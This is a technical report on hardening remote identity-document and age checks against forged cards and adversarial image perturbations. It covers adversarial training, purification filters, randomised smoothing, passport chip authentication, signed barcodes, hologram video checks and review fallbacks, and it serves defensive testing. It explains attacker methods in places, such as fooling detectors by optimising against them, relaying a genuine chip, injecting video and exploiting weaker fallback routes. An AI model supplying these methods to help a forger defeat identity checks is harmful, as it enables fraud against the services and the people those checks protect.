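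A service's replies can also give information away. If it tells a fraudster that the name and document number matched but the birth date didn't, the fraudster can keep trying dates until one is accepted. NIST requires services to prevent unsuccessful applicants from working out which of their details were correct. A tester can check this by submitting several applications, each with a different field wrong, and comparing the error messages, response times and next steps. If any of these vary with the wrong field, an attacker can use the difference to complete a stolen record.

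## Hardening the models and measuring the result

A service that cannot check the issuer's records depends more on its models' analysis of the image. The supplier can make those models harder to fool by changing how it trains them, by cleaning or screening the images, or by combining the models' results from many copies of an image with noise added. Each method reduces accuracy, takes more computing time or causes genuine documents to be wrongly rejected. Most of the evidence comes from tests on everyday photographs, and many defences that first looked strong failed against attacks designed for them.

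### Adversarial training

In ordinary training, software shows the model an image, measures the loss against the correct answer and adjusts the model's weights to lower it. Adversarial training adds a search before each adjustment. The software first looks for the altered image x′, within a distance ε of the original x, that makes the loss as large as possible. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that altered image. If θ stands for the weights and t for the correct answer, training tries to solve

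min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ of L(f_θ(x′), t) ], with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Madry and colleagues gave the method this form and set a limit of 8 brightness steps that became standard for small photographs.

The inner search has no exact solution for a deep network, so the software approximates it. It calculates the gradient, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit, and repeats. If the limit is 4 brightness levels and each move is 2, a pixel that starts at 120 may go to 122, then 124, and the software cuts a third move to 126 back to 124. Three rounds add three gradient calculations to the one that updates the weights, so training takes roughly four times as much computing as usual.

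*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examined four strong image classifiers trained with a three-round search and a limit of 4 steps per pixel. On ordinary photographs in 1,000 categories, the best classifier was right 79.7% of the time, and 62.3% under AutoAttack. The weakest scored 71.0% and 42.2%. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, the most robust model in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) scored 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% when an attack could change each pixel by up to 8 steps. Even on this easier task, one of the best defences misclassified about a quarter of the images under attack.

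Bunzel mainly examined how much accuracy robust models lose on clean images, which most papers leave out. Across 30 robust models for the 1,000-category task, clean accuracy averaged 8.52 points below that of ordinary models with the same design. For CIFAR-10, the average loss was 7.92 points, counting only exact matches. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024, so it may not reflect some recent improvement.

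These losses do not translate directly to printed text, which is much easier to recognise than a thousand kinds of object. But small losses in accuracy per character add up over a field. A model that reads each digit correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, will misread an eight-digit birth date for about 80 of 10,000 honest applicants. At 99.5% per digit, it will misread about 390.

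The closest evidence for text readers is in *STR-Cert*, where Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska (2024) trained small recognisers on words in photographs with different values of ε. More adversarial training made the readings more stable but less accurate, and the trade-off depended on the recogniser's design. For two recognisers that process text in sequence, accuracy dropped markedly once ε went above 0.05, with little gain in stability. For a transformer, the same happened at about 0.025. A supplier therefore can't assume that a value of ε that suits another model will suit its own.

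The larger problem is that the model learns to withstand the kind of change it saw in training. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (*DiffBreak*, 2024) attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels. They limited the changes by visual similarity instead of capping the change to each pixel, and the model classified only 0.78% of the images correctly. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark of 16 models, nine attacks and 20 strengths in which worst-case accuracy across the attacks was below random guessing. A text reader trained against faint noise may still fail against the watermarks described earlier.

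Robustness to small changes does not mean that a model judges images as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust models confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each model matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to set it against another model, which is about chance. The majority view of the other participants matched those choices at least 85% of the time. A robust text recognition model could likewise disagree with people about a smudged digit.

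### Filtering and detection

A filter changes the image before the model receives it. Blurring, compression and resizing take little computation, but in the earlier tests they either left much of the attack working or damaged the text. More elaborate filters use a second neural network. In diffusion purification, the software adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, uses an image generator to remove the noise in many small steps, and then passes the result to the ordinary model.

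This is slow, and it is particularly risky for documents because the generator has to reconstruct whatever the noise hid. An error too small to matter in a photograph of a dog can change a digit in a birth date. The process may also erase traces of forgery, so the authenticity checks should still receive the original file.

*Keep It Real* (2025) tested learned image compressors as filters. These shrink an image and rebuild it with a neural network. One called Hyperprior did well against attacks that calculated gradients through it but failed when the attacker used an approximation instead. Another, designed to rebuild realistic detail, lost only a little accuracy under the same adaptive attacks. That is encouraging for photographs, but realistic detail in a document number may still be wrong.

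A detector estimates whether someone has perturbed an image but doesn't try to remove the perturbation. It can be a network trained on clean and perturbed images, or it can read the text before and after mild filtering and flag the card if the two readings differ. The service can then reject the image or send it to a reviewer without having to recover the correct text.

Like forgery checks, detectors of adversarial images mainly burden honest applicants, who far outnumber attackers. A detector that flags 1% of clean images sends about 100 of every 10,000 honest applicants to review.

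An attacker who has the detector can search for an image that produces the false birth date, stays close to the original and also gets a low score from the detector. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites early work in which Carlini and Wagner showed that attackers could evade ten proposed detection methods this way.

### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training and filtering come with no guarantee. Randomised smoothing gives one, but only for small changes. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, describe the procedure:

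1. Make n copies of the image and add fresh random noise to each. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the model on every copy and take the most common answer.
3. From the vote, calculate a lower bound p on the probability that the model gives this answer to a noisy copy.
4. If p is above one half, report the answer with a certified radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, give no answer.

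Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a fraction p of the area under the curve to its left. The guarantee holds because a small change to the image moves its noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot change the vote much.

Suppose a crop of a birth year has 10,000 grey pixels, scaled from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the added noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.25. The model reads 2009 on all 1,000 noisy copies. With 99.9% confidence, the probability p of reading 2009 is at least 0.001^(1/1,000), or 0.9931. Φ⁻¹(0.9931) is about 2.46, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.46, or about 0.62. No change with an L2 (straight-line) distance below 0.62 can make the smoothed reader return another year. A change of 0.62 spread evenly over the crop would shift each pixel by about 1.6 brightness steps on a 0–255 scale.

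The radius excludes most other changes. Turning a single pixel from white to black is a change of 1, which is already outside the radius. A faint watermark that darkens 800 pixels by 0.1 each changes the image by a distance of 2.8. Repainting a 9 as a 4 might switch 30 pixels completely, a distance of 5.5.

A larger certified radius would not solve the repainted digit, because repainting changes the correct reading. If the certificate covered that edit, the text reader would still have to return 2009 from a card that now shows 2004. A certificate also guarantees only that an answer is stable, so if an authenticity check accepts a forged card, smoothing can certify that mistake.

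The method is also poorly suited to authenticity checks because few detectors could find a forgery in any of the noisy copies. Noise with σ of 0.25 typically changes a pixel's brightness by 64 steps, while the traces of a pasted digit may amount to two or three.

Running time is also a concern. Seferis and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 copies per image. At half a second per reading, a vision-language model would take 83 minutes to read 10,000 copies, unless the service ran them in parallel. Seferis and colleagues calculate that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies are enough, with little loss. In the birth-year example, however, cutting the number of unanimous copies from 10,000 to 100 would reduce the radius from 0.80 to 0.38.

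Vision-language models also phrase the same answer in different ways, which would split the vote. Seferis and colleagues use another language model to group answers with the same meaning. For a birth date, ordinary code can do this more safely by converting every answer to one format and requiring an exact match.

Shao and colleagues certified text recognisers without adding noise. Their software calculates upper and lower limits on every neuron's output, layer by layer, for all permitted pixel changes. For a CTC recogniser, it then lists the characters that could score highest at each slice and checks whether every combination still gives the same string. In the earlier example, slice 3 of JAN could change from A to a blank without affecting the result, because slice 2 would still be read as A. If slice 3 could change to U, certification would fail.

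The test used 200 correctly read words from each of six collections. At a limit of 0.001 per pixel, the software certified between 88% and 99.5% of them, depending on the recogniser and the collection. At 0.005, a little over one brightness step if the scale runs from 0 to 1, it certified between 11% and 74.5%. A word without a certificate may still be safe, because the calculated limits are wider than the true ones. The recognisers had fewer than a million weights, far fewer than a commercial reader is likely to have, and each word took between 14 and 92 seconds on average. The method is too slow and covers too little to check live applications, but a supplier could use it to compare small recognisers during development.

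### ArmorOCR and deceptive text

A recent defence called ArmorOCR deals with a different weakness, text that people can read but models overlook or misread. In *ArmorOCR* (August 2026), Cao, Li and colleagues collected 383 images of such text in 13 categories. Some show mirrored or tiny writing, some form letters from dots or lines, and others blend a word into an AI-generated landscape. In a separate test on 500 matched pairs, Qwen3-VL-8B, a publicly available vision-language model, answered 99.4% of questions correctly when the text was plain and 25.8% when it was disguised.

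The researchers retrained that model in two stages. In the first, a copy of the model acted as a teacher. The teacher received the correct answer and a version of the image, for instance rotated or shrunk, in which the text was easier to see. The model in training received only the original image and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each piece of the reply. In the second stage, the model received rewards for finding text, reading it and answering questions about it.

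Accuracy on the 383 images rose from 29.8% to 57.1%, ahead of every other model in the comparison, and the model did about as well as before on three ordinary text-reading tests. On 400 images made with methods absent from training, accuracy rose from 7.5% to 59.3%. Preparing the data and training the model took about 3,600 accelerator-hours, but a reply takes 0.81 seconds, compared with 47 and 74 seconds for two methods that reason at length or edit the image while answering.

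The gains are real, but they are not evidence that ArmorOCR resists computed perturbations, because Cao and colleagues did not test it against them. The test images disguise text visibly and by a recognisable rule, usually to hide a word, and none were calculated from a model's gradients. In a computed attack, a card might show 2009 in ordinary type, but the model would read it as 2004.

Even on visible distortion, ArmorOCR improved least in the categories closest to a photographed card. Its accuracy on blur, reflections and other capture faults rose from 40.0% to 43.3%, which is one more correct image out of 30. On low-contrast text it fell from 45.7% to 42.9%, which is one fewer out of 35. Gemini 3 Flash, a general model without this training, scored 66.7% and 74.3% on the same categories. Most of ArmorOCR's improvement came from disguises such as dot patterns and hidden words, which would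 serve no purpose on an identity card.

### Why strong results collapse

Many published defences have failed because the original test was too weak. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* recounts the best-known cases. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference, found that seven relied on hiding their gradients, and got past all seven. A later team examined thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020 and broke them all.

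A defence hides its gradients when it prevents attack software from calculating which way to change the pixels, even though a harmful change exists. Converting an image to black and white can do this. If every pixel below 128 becomes black and the rest become white, changing a pixel from 100 to 101 has no effect on the output, so the calculated gradient is zero and a standard attack stops. But changing a pixel from 127 to 128 turns it white. An attacker can find such changes by replacing the sharp threshold with a gentle slope when calculating gradients, then testing the altered image on the real system.

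Kassis and colleagues (2025) found a subtler version of this fault in tests of diffusion purification. The filter runs in many stages, and earlier software made small errors when calculating gradients back through them. The filter also adds random noise, so the same image can pass once and fail the next time, yet many tests had tried each image only once. The table shows how much the gradient calculation and the number of tries affected the measured accuracy of one filter, DiffPure, on perturbed CIFAR-10 images.

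| How the test counted a correct result | Approximate gradients | Accurate gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of ten filtered copies correct | 72.27% | 39.45% |
| No error in ten filtered copies | 32.81% | 17.19% |

The lower row matters to a service that filters each upload once and allows retries, because the attacker needs only one error.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) had already reported a similar gap for DiffPure, with 81.45% accuracy under an approximate attack and 46.84% under one that used full gradients. Developers of newer filters repeated the mistake of testing against weak attacks. One such filter, MimicDiffusion, builds its output from pure noise and uses the submitted image only as guidance. Standard software does not calculate gradients through that guidance by default, so the original attack had almost no useful signal. Its developers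 reported 92.67% accuracy under attack. With correct gradients, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% by majority vote, which is the fairer comparison, and 2.73% when a single error in 128 copies counted as a failure.

Testing with weak attacks can also rank defences in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues included five defences in their transfer benchmark. The table compares the basic I-FGSM attack with GRA, one of the stronger methods they tested.

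| Defence | Errors under I-FGSM | Errors under GRA |
|---|---|---|
| HGD, a denoising network | 5.9% | 73.6% |
| DiffPure | 8.7% | 41.3% |
| Randomised smoothing | 26.2% | 43.1% |
| Adversarial training | 39.7% | 49.7% |
| NRP, a purifying network | 42.3% | 75.4% |

HGD does best in the middle column but almost worst in the last, so the middle column alone would mislead a buyer. Adversarial training looks poor in the middle column, probably because of the clean-image errors mentioned earlier, but the stronger attack adds only ten points to its figure. Neither attack took the defences into account, so an adaptive attack could do more damage to all five.

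One easy check for hidden gradients is to attack the model with no limit on how much the image can change. Every attack should then succeed, because the attacker could replace the whole picture. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) ran this check on models that read marks on ballots. One unlimited attack still left a model 16% "robust", so the attack was missing errors that had to exist. A tester should also see success rise with the size of the change, and should keep running the attack until more rounds stop helping.

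Standard attack suites catch many of these faults. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) explains that AutoAttack combines four methods, including one that uses no gradients. *Auto-ART* reports that when its developers retested more than 50 defended models, they found that the robustness of most had been overstated by over 10 percentage points. But a fixed suite can't adapt to a new defence, so RobustBench, the public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, and notes that these can't be standardised. The supplier of a document check needs someone to study its particular filter, detector and voting rule, and then try to defeat them together.

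### A test plan

The tester should choose the documents, goals and budgets and record them in writing before running any attack. For the age check, the test set might contain 300 specimen cards for the text reader, 300 forged cards that the service currently rejects, and 1,000 genuine cards photographed in ordinary conditions. The developers should not see these images, or they may tune the defence to this set.

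The attack budget limits both pixel changes and the number of attempts. Testing with limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps per pixel will show how quickly attack success rises, and testing a visible mark confined to a set area will cover the watermark attacks. The number of attempts should match the service's own limit. Each altered image needs the same clean and random-noise controls as in the earlier tests.

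The tester can then run the attacks in the same order as before, first using surrogate models, then limited queries, then full access. Full-access attacks should target both the model and every defence around it. At least one attack should use a kind of perturbation that the defence was not trained on. If the defence is randomised, the tester should submit each image as many times as the service allows.

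Most importantly, the tester has to compute new perturbations for the hardened system. The table gives invented results for one attack on an age check, first with the images that fooled the original system and then with images made for the hardened one.

| Result | Original system | Hardened system, old images | Hardened system, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult birth year returned, of 300 | 60 | 3 | 45 |
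| Another wrong but plausible date | 24 | 9 | 21 |
| Unreadable or rejected | 30 | 48 | 54 |
| Read correctly | 186 | 240 | 180 |
| Forged cards accepted, of 300 | 90 | 12 | 75 |
| Genuine cards rejected, of 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 50 |

Hardening appeared to remove 95% of the false adult readings when tested on the old images, but it removed 25% on the new ones. It also led the service to reject 30 more genuine cards per 1,000, or about 300 more among 9,900 honest applicants. Whether hardening is worthwhile depends on how many attackers the service expects and what happens to the people it turns away.

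A single "robust accuracy" would hide most of this, because it would merge false birth dates, unreadable cards and missed forgeries into one figure.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose an attack fails on all 300 specimen cards. Its true success rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper 95% bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

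p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%

When no attack succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. A single success in 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%. The tester would need about 3,000 trials without a success to lower the bound to 0.1%.

Even a 1% success rate matters if attackers can easily make many attempts, because one who submits 100 independent images has a 63% chance that at least one will work.

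The trials also have to be independent. Ten photographs of each of 30 cards make 300 images, but if the result depends entirely on the card, they amount to only 30 trials. If none succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate would then be 9.5%. Testing more people's cards, with different digits in the field, is more informative than taking extra photographs of the same card.

The test also needs a large sample of genuine cards. If a service rejects 2% of them, a test with 300 cards will usually produce between 2 and 11 rejections, so the tester could easily miss a rise to 3%. Running the same photographs through the old and new versions makes a difference easier to detect, because the tester can count the cards whose result changed.

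The 1% bound applies only to the attack the tester ran, on documents like those in the set. It accounts for chance in the choice of cards but not for the possibility of a better attack. After the standard attack, DiffPure with majority voting still classified 39.45% of images correctly. When Kassis and colleagues switched to smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, the figure for the same classifier fell to 3.13%, even though they used 128 copies in the vote instead of ten. More trials of the standard attack would have made the 39.45% estimate more precise but would not have revealed the drop to 3.13%.

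## Using signed chip data, signed barcodes and video of security features

Even a hardened model has to infer a birth date from pixels, which an attacker can change. Many passports also store the birth date on a chip as digitally signed data. The issuing country calculates the signature from the data with a secret key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. Verification is an exact calculation that doesn't use a model, so a perturbation can't cause an error in it. An attacker instead has to copy genuine signed data, use someone else's document or get the service to skip the check.

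### Checking a passport chip

The reader first has to unlock the chip with a key that it calculates from the document number, birth date and expiry date, which it usually takes from the MRZ. (Some cards also have a short access number that the applicant can type in.) Text recognition therefore still matters, but a misreading does less damage. If a perturbation makes the software read the 17-year-old's birth year in the MRZ as 2004, the key is wrong and the chip stays locked, so the attack causes a failed reading rather than a false date.

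ICAO's *Doc 9303, Machine Readable Travel Documents, Part 1* introduces the passport standard, and a later part on security describes the check itself, called passive authentication. The eighth edition was still current in November 2026, according to ICAO. The check has five steps:

1. Read the chip's security object. This contains a list of hashes, the issuer's signature on the list and the certificate of the office that signed it. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and each group of data on the chip has its own.
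2. Verify that certificate with the country's root certificate, which the service must already have from a trusted source.
3. Check that the country has not revoked the signing certificate.
4. Verify the signature on the list with the public key in the certificate.
5. Read the data, calculate the hashes again and compare them with the list.

If a forger changes the birth date in the chip data from 090512 to 040512 and corrects the check digits, the new data no longer match the hash on the list. If the forger also replaces that hash, the signature on the list becomes invalid, and producing a new one requires the issuer's secret key.

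A forger can also create a set of keys and certificates in a country's name and sign anything with them. The signatures will be valid, and only the second step exposes the fraud. ICAO's *Doc 9303, Machine Readable Travel Documents, Part 12* (2021) therefore requires a separate way of confirming a country's first root certificate, and gives a phone call or an email as examples. The standard also recommends checking that the country code agrees in the certificates, the chip data and the MRZ, and that the signing certificate covers this type of document. Otherwise, a fake passport from one country might be accepted when it was signed with another country's key for residence permits.

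The revocation list covers signing certificates, not individual passports. A passport reported stolen still passes all five steps, so the service needs a separate check for lost and stolen documents. A passport obtained by fraud also passes, because the issuer signed it.

Hornek (2026) warns in *ICAO Doc 9303 & Post Quantum Cryptography (PQC)* that quantum computers could eventually break these signatures, and that passports signed now may be valid for ten years. ICAO is working on replacement signature schemes.

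### Copied data, relayed chips and borrowed passports

A signature stays valid when someone copies the data, and ICAO notes that passive authentication does not prevent exact copying of a chip's contents. In a remote check, the attacker may not need a blank chip to copy the data onto. If an app reads the data and sends them to a server, a modified app could send a file saved from the passport months earlier, and every hash would still match.

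Some chips hold a second secret key in protected memory so that readers can detect copies. In active authentication, the reader sends the chip 8 random bytes and the chip returns a signature that depends on them. The reader checks the signature with a public key stored on the chip, whose hash is included in the issuer's signed list. An attacker who has only the copied data has the public key but not the secret one, and so cannot produce a valid signature for new random bytes. A related method, chip authentication, uses the chip's secret key to set up an encrypted connection that only the genuine chip can continue.

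Both tests are optional for the issuer. A service that skips the test whenever the public key is missing is easy to fool, because someone copying the chip can leave out the file that holds the key. The signed list will still contain that file's hash, so the service should check the list to see whether the chip should support the test. The server should also choose the random bytes and verify the reply itself. If the applicant's phone does this and reports only the result, anyone who can modify the app can make it report a pass.

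A genuine chip can also answer the server from a distance. In a relay attack, the applicant's phone forwards the server's messages to another device next to the real passport, perhaps in another city, and returns the chip's replies. The random bytes show only that a genuine chip is answering now, not that the applicant is holding it. Das and colleagues list relays among the weaknesses of chip checks.

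The 17-year-old can more simply borrow her older sister's passport. The signature is valid, the chip is original and the birth date is an adult's, so the service has to rely on comparing the chip's portrait with live video of her face. The signed portrait is a reliable reference because perturbing it after the passport is issued would make the hash check fail. The live video has no such protection, and an attacker may inject a false one, so the service also needs to protect the camera feed.

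### Signed barcodes and mobile licences

A forger can put any birth date in an ordinary licence barcode, but a signed barcode also carries the issuer's signature. The eighth edition of the ICAO standard includes signed barcodes, called visible digital seals, for visas and emergency travel documents (*Veridos Welcomes New ICAO Travel Document Specifications*, Printed Electronics Now, 2021).

Unlike a passport chip, the seal does not contain the signing certificate, so the issuing country has to publish it. ICAO says the verification software should fetch new certificates and revocation lists at least every 24 hours. Because someone can copy a valid seal onto a document with different printed details, the service must then compare the signed data with the printed MRZ, either by eye or with text recognition, which ICAO calls "often a challenging problem in practice".

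An adversarial perturbation could interfere with that comparison. Suppose a forger puts the seal from an adult's visa on a visa that gives her own birth year, 2009. If a perturbation makes the software misread the printed year as the one in the seal, the two will appear to match. Recording the seal's data doesn't help, because the data describe someone else. A signed barcode also can't respond to a random challenge, so the software can't distinguish an exact copy from the original.

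Driving licences can use stronger methods, such as the passive and active authentication that ISO (2017) specifies for licences with machine-readable data. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 18013-5, covers mobile driving licences, which are signed credentials stored on a phone. The issuer signs a list of hashes, as on a passport chip, but each fact has its own hash. The holder can therefore share a signed statement that she is over 18 without revealing her birth date. The phone also signs each exchange with its own secret key, and the issuer's signed data include the matching public key.

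| Data carrier | Signed by the issuer | Can the service detect an exact copy of the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence barcode | No | No |
| Signed barcode | Yes | No |
| Passport chip | Yes | Only if the chip supports a test for copies |
| Mobile driving licence | Yes | Yes, with the key in the phone |

NIST's 2025 guidelines reserve their highest category of identity evidence for documents with data that the service can verify through the issuer's signature. But if someone uses a forged card to pass a photograph check and obtain a digital wallet, the wallet may hold false data with a valid signature, and every service that trusts the issuer will accept that data. The French and German agencies' work on enrolment in the EU wallet therefore matters even to services that never examine a photograph themselves.

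### Who can use these checks remotely

The Biometrics Institute's *20-year Anniversary Report* counted 145 countries that issued passports with chips in 2020, and roughly 1 billion such passports in circulation. There are probably more now, but a service can verify a chip only if it has the issuing country's root certificate.

Countries share their certificates through ICAO's Public Key Directory. It had 107 participants at the end of 2025, according to ICAO's *PKD Board Annual Report 2025* (2026), and its published list held root certificates from 95 issuers. Joining the directory is not enough to make a country's passports verifiable. Nigeria was already a participant in 2025 but completed its integration only in 2026, as Biometric Update's *Nigeria achieves full ICAO PKD integration for its biometric passport* reports. A service can also get certificates directly from countries, but this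 takes more work.

Private companies have had limited access to the directory. Fifty joined a pilot that let them use its data until September 2026, when ICAO planned to replace the pilot with a paid programme. A new version of the directory opened in March 2026 and, according to ICAO (2026), also shares keys for identity cards, signed barcodes and digital travel credentials, which hold passport data in digital form. ICAO expects the new system to let airlines and airports offer document checks by smartphone.

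Digital identity wallets are at an earlier stage. EU countries have until the end of 2026 to offer one, and each US state decides whether to issue mobile driving licences. A legal deadline is poor evidence of how many applicants have a wallet on their phone, so a service has to count how many of its own applicants do.

Applicants' equipment also limits how many of them can use a chip check. The phone must have a short-range radio (NFC) that can read the chip, and the service generally needs an app, because ordinary web browsers can't read passport chips. Suppose 80% of applicants have a document with a chip, 90% of those have a suitable phone, and 85% of those manage to read the chip. Only about 61% of all applicants then complete the check, and a supplier who reports "85% success" is counting only those who had both a chip and a suitable phone.

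Some genuine chips will fail because the software is out of date. PACE, a more secure method of unlocking a chip, is replacing the older Basic Access Control. Countries must support PACE from January 2027 and stop issuing chips with the old method a year later, according to Identity Week's *Deprecation of Basic Access Control (BAC)*. Chip readers must support both until 2038, and some passports already work only with PACE. The Dutch identity agency, RvIG, warns in *New encoding of biometric data* that documents with a new format for faces and fingerprints begin circulating in 2026. Software without the update may be unable to read the portrait.

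### Checking a hologram on video

Applicants without a readable chip still have to present the document to a camera. A video can show how a hologram changes as the card moves. The hologram often lies over the portrait, which makes the photo harder to replace.

*Verification of Dynamic Holographic Behavior in Identity Documents* (Pouliquen, Chazalon and colleagues, July 2026) tested how well software can check this. Several of the researchers work for IDnow, a verification company. Their method, HoloVerif, straightens the card in every frame and crops the area around the hologram. It then subtracts each pixel's median colour over the whole video. This removes most of the portrait and printed background, which stay nearly the same from frame to frame, and leaves the hologram's changing colours.

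For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 80 in most frames and flashes to 200 when the card tilts, its median is 80. Subtracting the median leaves 0 in most frames and 120 in the flash. The software then weakens dull or grey areas and keeps bright, strongly coloured ones. A neural network classifies each frame by whether it looks like the expected hologram, and the card passes if enough frames do.

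The researchers made 1,200 attack videos with three phones. For 550 of them, they filmed a printed copy, sometimes with glare, coloured lamps or a moving laser to imitate a hologram. For another 200, they swapped two or three printed copies in front of the camera, each showing the hologram in a different state. The other 450 used handmade holograms, from plain shiny film to cut-out shapes that imitated the real design. None of these videos were in the training data.

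The table shows the share of attacks that each method missed. The first method checks for changes typical of any hologram, and the second is a general classifier that can use any difference between genuine and forged cards. The last row comes from an older collection that the researchers also used.

| Attack | Earlier hologram detector (WSL) | General classifier | HoloVerif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed copy, including special lighting | 19% | 18% | 7% |
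| Swapped printed copies | 86% | 10% | 72% |
| Handmade hologram | 98% | 48% | 39% |
| Replaced portrait, with part of the real hologram left | 8% | 30% | 41% |

HoloVerif was much better than the earlier detector at spotting handmade holograms, but it still missed 39% of them. The miss rate varied from 10% for plain film to 67% for film with a leaf pattern. Tripling the frame rate hardly changed the results.

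Swapping works because the printed copy in view for most of the video becomes the median image, and subtracting it from frames that show the other copy leaves a difference that resembles a hologram. HoloVerif also ignores the order of the frames, so it cannot distinguish a smooth change from a sudden one. Pouliquen and colleagues suggest modelling the order or adding a check to detect swaps.

The general classifier caught 90% of the swaps, but only 17% when the researchers first subtracted the background. It had apparently relied on details such as print texture rather than on the hologram, and a perturbation may be able to disturb those details. Running both methods and rejecting any card that fails either one would catch more forgeries, though the researchers did not measure this.

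The study reports no rejection rate for genuine cards, but its other scores on the older collection imply that HoloVerif rejected roughly 6% of the genuine videos and the general classifier roughly 9%. A service that rejected every card flagged by either method could therefore turn away up to 15% of honest applicants. A simpler version of HoloVerif caught 88% of the handmade holograms, but its scores imply that it rejected about 30% of the genuine videos. The researchers had no new genuine cards to film, and all the genuine cards in the older collection shared one hologram design. A service that accepts thousands of document types would need to train and test a model for many different holograms.

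Pouliquen and colleagues did not test adversarial perturbations, and excluded deepfakes and injected video. Their method suggests why a perturbation would be harder to use here than on a still image. A fixed pattern printed on the card appears in every frame, so it becomes part of the median, and subtracting the median removes most of it. An attacker showing a card to the camera needs something that changes as the card moves, in the right colours and in the right place.

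Injected video removes much of that difficulty, because the attacker can alter every frame separately. Suppose the video has 50 frames and the card passes if at least 15 of them look right. If the attack has an independent 20% chance of working on each frame, the card passes in about 6% of attempts. At 40%, it passes in about 95%. Neighbouring frames look alike, so their results won't be independent, but the example shows that many frames give little protection once an attack works on enough of them.

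A service can make prerecorded video less useful to an attacker by asking for a random sequence of movements, such as tilting the card left and then up. An attacker who can generate the requested video in real time may still pass, so the tester should try injected video as well as cards in front of a real camera.

### Fallback and human review

A strong check protects a service only if forgers can't avoid it. Suppose 80% of applicants use the chip check, which accepts 0.1% of forgeries, and the rest upload a photograph to a check that accepts 10%. A forger can choose the photograph by claiming that her phone can't read chips, so the rate that matters is 10%, even though the average weighted by the number of applicants is about 2%.

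Refusing everyone whose chip check fails would be unfair. ICAO says that a passport with an unreadable chip is still valid, though border officers should inspect it and its holder more closely. ICAO also does not treat a revoked certificate or a failed signature as enough on its own to make a passport invalid. Its guidance on border checks distinguishes between success, no response from a chip, and failed verification. When no chip responds, the officer should find out whether the document is supposed to have one.

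A remote service can follow a similar rule, with more detail about why the check failed:

| Result | Next step |
|---|---|
| Signature valid, chip passes the test for copies, face matches | Accept, and record the birth date from the chip |
| Signature valid, but the chip has no test for copies | Also check the issuer's record or the hologram |
| Document should have a chip, but the phone can't read it | Offer another attempt or another phone, then send to review |
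| Certificate missing or revocation list out of date | Update the certificates and try again, then send to review |
| Data don't match the signed list, the chip fails the test for copies, or the printed and chip data differ | Send to a specialist and don't allow a new attempt with a photograph alone |
| Document type has no chip | Check the image and the issuer's record, and send to review if no record is available |

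The service should be careful when deciding that a document has no chip, because a forger can leave off the printed symbol that marks passports with one. A perturbation might also make the software mistake a current passport for an older type without a chip. The service should keep its own list of which documents have chips, by country, type and issue date, and treat doubtful cases as documents that should have one.

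A reviewer also needs evidence that the software didn't have, because the photograph alone may not expose a good forgery. The service could ask for a second document, invite the applicant to an office, or arrange a live call in which the reviewer asks the applicant to move the card. The issuer's record helps with any of these checks.

This rule delays some honest applicants. In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, 9,900 are honest. Suppose 6,000 of them complete the chip check and 1,900 have a chip that their phone can't read at first. Half of those 1,900 succeed on another attempt, which leaves 950 for review. Of the 2,000 whose documents have no chip, 500 need a review because the service can't reach the issuer's records. In total, 1,450 honest applicants, or about 15%, need a review. If the 100 forgers also go to review and each case takes ten minutes, reviewers spend about 258 hours.

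In return, the service accepts fewer forgeries. Automatically falling back on the photograph check would let through about 10 of the 100. If reviewers with new evidence accept 2, the rule stops 8 more forgers, with about 32 hours of work for each. If one in ten of the honest people sent to review gives up, the service also loses 145 customers. A bank may find this worthwhile. A website that only needs to know whether a visitor is an adult may prefer to accept a signed "over 18" statement from those who can provide one and offer the others an in-person check.

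The burden of these checks will fall mostly on people with older phones, documents without chips, or passports from countries that don't share their certificates. The service should therefore report completion rates, waiting times and wrongful rejections separately for these groups. A tester should also try every route a forger might, including claiming to have no suitable phone, abandoning the chip check halfway and starting again on another device. If any of these leads to automatic acceptance from a photograph alone, a forger only has to defeat the photograph check.
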